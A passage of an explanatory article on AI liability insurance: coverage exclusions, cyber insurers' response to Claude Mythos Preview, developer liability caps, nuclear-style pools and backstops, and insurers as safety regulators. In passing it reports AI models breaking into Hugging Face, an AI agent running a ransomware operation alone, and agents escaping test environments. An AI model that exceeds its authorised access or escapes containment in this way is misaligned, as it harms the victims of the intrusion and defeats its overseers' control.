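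The dispute over "arising out of" affects these figures too. The researchers read Verisk's exclusion narrowly and counted only three threats as excluded by it, compared with 39 by Berkley's. If Verisk's exclusion proved as broad as Berkley's, the affirmative share could fall to about 49%.

A companion study found little relation between what insurers cover and the harms recorded. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the researchers found no drift among 3,054 public incidents, perhaps partly because a model's slow decline rarely makes the news. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products cover it.

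The map also includes a danger that insurance doesn't address well. An agent is especially easy to exploit if it can see private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. The travel firm's assistant can do all three. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of these abilities before looking for insurance. They also found no insurance product that covers the combined losses when one model fails at many insured companies.

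### How Mythos affected cyber insurance

Insurers saw with Claude Mythos Preview that one model's new skill can disrupt a business they thought they understood. Cyber insurers had years of claims data, but it came from a time when sophisticated attacks required skilled people. Simon Hughes of Cowbell, quoted by CSIS, said that Mythos could find flaws on a scale "beyond what anyone is capable of defending against".

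William Altman of the risk modeller CyberCube explained how AI agents could change which firms get attacked. A criminal group with a 5% chance of extorting $100,000 from a small travel firm can expect $5,000 on average. If the attack requires $20,000 of skilled work, the group will choose a richer target, but if an AI agent can do the work for $500, the travel firm becomes worth attacking. An underwriter who relies on past claims from small firms would then charge too little. In July, the security firm Sysdig described the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out alone after a person chose the target.

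By restricting access to Mythos, Anthropic also made it harder for insurers to assess the model. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June that underwriters could not evaluate the most advanced models because few people had access to them and the public tests had become too easy. It said underwriters were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". It also found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Most of that period came before Mythos, so the model can't explain the whole decline.

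Insurers have responded partly by changing the wording of their policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that agents raise new questions about what counts as a hack. Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Still, none of the summer's incidents caused substantial harm, and defenders have used Mythos to repair flaws. It isn't yet clear whether cyber insurers will pay more claims because of Mythos.

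### Who pays when the cover runs out?

Developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported limit.

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. Companies include many such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these are not forecasts. But the insurance broker Aon has also said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity to cover the developers of the most advanced models.

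Suppose a model causes $20 billion in damage and its developer has $300 million of insurance, so the insurers pay 1.5% of the loss. If courts hold the developer liable for the rest, it pays from its own assets and its shareholders lose money. Once those assets are gone, the victims receive no further compensation unless the government helps them. Some developers have considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help with planning, but the parent still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

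Developers also limit by contract what customers can recover from them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the travel firm pays OpenAI $30,000 a year and loses $500,000 because of the model, it can recover at most $30,000. The large developers protect customers against copyright claims, but not against most other losses.

These terms don't bind outsiders, who never signed them, but outsiders have to go to court without a contract to rely on. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the models broke in. It asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when the CSIS paper appeared. The Trump administration now favours legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which will lead to more disputes over who pays,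 according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

### Allen's four proposals

In the CSIS paper, Allen argues that an activity businesses can't insure is, for many of them, effectively prohibited. He proposes four interventions.

The first is a national incident database, modelled on the one to which American pilots report near misses. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously and with some legal protection, but would have to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Allen thinks AI reports pose less of a security problem than reports of software flaws, because an attacker learns nothing from a wrong medical code. That is true of the medical code, but a report on how an agent escaped from a test environment could be very useful to an attacker. Insurers would still need a denominator to turn the incidents into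 rates.

Second, state and federal officials would review the exclusions before insurers adopt broader ones. They would recommend how broad the exclusions should be, identify which losses businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each kind of policy covers AI.

Third, Congress would prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses, to begin only when there is enough data to design it.

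Finally, governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers need not rely on what customers tell them. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations, starting in July 2027. Companies whose systems pass could use the result as evidence in court. The idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit that paid for Allen's research.

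The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This removes one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still want repeat business. Unlisted hazards are a separate problem. A bill in Ohio would protect a verified company from lawsuits only for the kinds of risk its verifier had checked.

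Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, doubt that AI needs special help. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. Allen answers that better data would help that market develop faster and that an unused backstop would cost nothing. The claim about the backstop overlooks how a promised rescue affects the care companies take.

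### Backstops and pools

Governments have stepped in when insurers would not carry a catastrophic risk alone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance, under which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. The AIUC-led report warns that the backstop works as a subsidy and may encourage carelessness. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Carpenter, who co-wrote "Dark Speculation", wants the government to copy another part of the terrorism programme and have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters.

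Allen prefers the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power plants. Each operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute to a shared pool, which the government backs.

The AIUC-led report outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally and one developer's model caused $30 billion in damage, that developer's private cover would pay $0.5 billion, the pool $20 billion and the government the remaining $9.5 billion. Each developer would contribute $4 billion to the pool, including the four whose models did not cause the damage, so each would have a strong reason to care how safely its rivals work.

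Allen acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas companies have connected AI models to millions of business processes. Everyone knows which plant failed after a nuclear accident, but lawyers could argue for years over whether one model caused a wave of AI losses. Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack.

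Leung and colleagues think a government backstop is likely to appear last, after contractual protection, shared insurers and reinsurance pools. They also think a backstop is more likely to encourage carelessness than any of the alternatives, and no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. Investors could also carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value when a defined event occurs, but there is no agreed definition of such an event for AI.

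### Should cover be compulsory?

A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether a catastrophe costs $50 billion or $500 billion, so liability gives it little additional reason to prevent the larger one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for developers to be required to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators are, partly so that insurers would examine developers' safety work.

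Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a narrow insurance mandate that would require only a few major developers to insure, and only against catastrophes. Ideally they would use a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself, because no outsider's money would be at stake. Trout rejects a broader mandate that also covers routine losses, because market pressure already gives companies reasons to prevent many of them. He works for AIUC, although the company did not fund the research. He and two colleagues have since proposed a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research (Dattani, 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*).

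Compulsory insurance works only if someone is willing to sell it. If the law required $20 billion of insurance and the market offered $300 million, the law would amount to a ban on development unless a pool or a backstop supplied the rest.

### Can insurers make developers safer?

Supporters of compulsory cover expect insurers to act as private regulators. LawAI, an institute for law and AI, points out that insurers have a direct interest in preventing accidents they must pay for. An insurer can charge careful customers less, inspect their work and refuse to cover those who ignore its conditions. American fire insurers founded the body that still writes widely used fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests. In the 2010s, cyber insurers helped make it normal for companies to ask for a second proof of identity at login, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become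 AI Safety Champions*.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators. The insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

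Insurers find it even harder to encourage safety when nobody has identified the hazards. Fire insurers could offer discounts for sprinklers because they knew what fires do and could compare losses in buildings with and without sprinklers. Insurers can't calculate a discount for preventing a hazard nobody has described. If they reward developers for passing a fixed set of tests, developers may move staff from open-ended searches for new hazards to the tests that lower their premiums.

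An underwriter can set conditions of cover without a complete list of what an AI system might do. A travel firm using AI agents could be required to cap daily refunds, get the owner's consent for every booking change and block its code tool from the internet. A developer could be required to release its systems gradually, keep complete records of what its agents do and be able to shut them down quickly. The underwriter can't say how much each condition is worth, but can refuse cover to a firm that doesn't meet it.

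An insurer could require a developer to report any dangerous capability it discovers after release. But if the developer expects a higher premium or a cancelled policy after each report, it has a reason to search less. The requirement is more likely to work if the policy guarantees that the developer will not lose that year's cover for reporting promptly.
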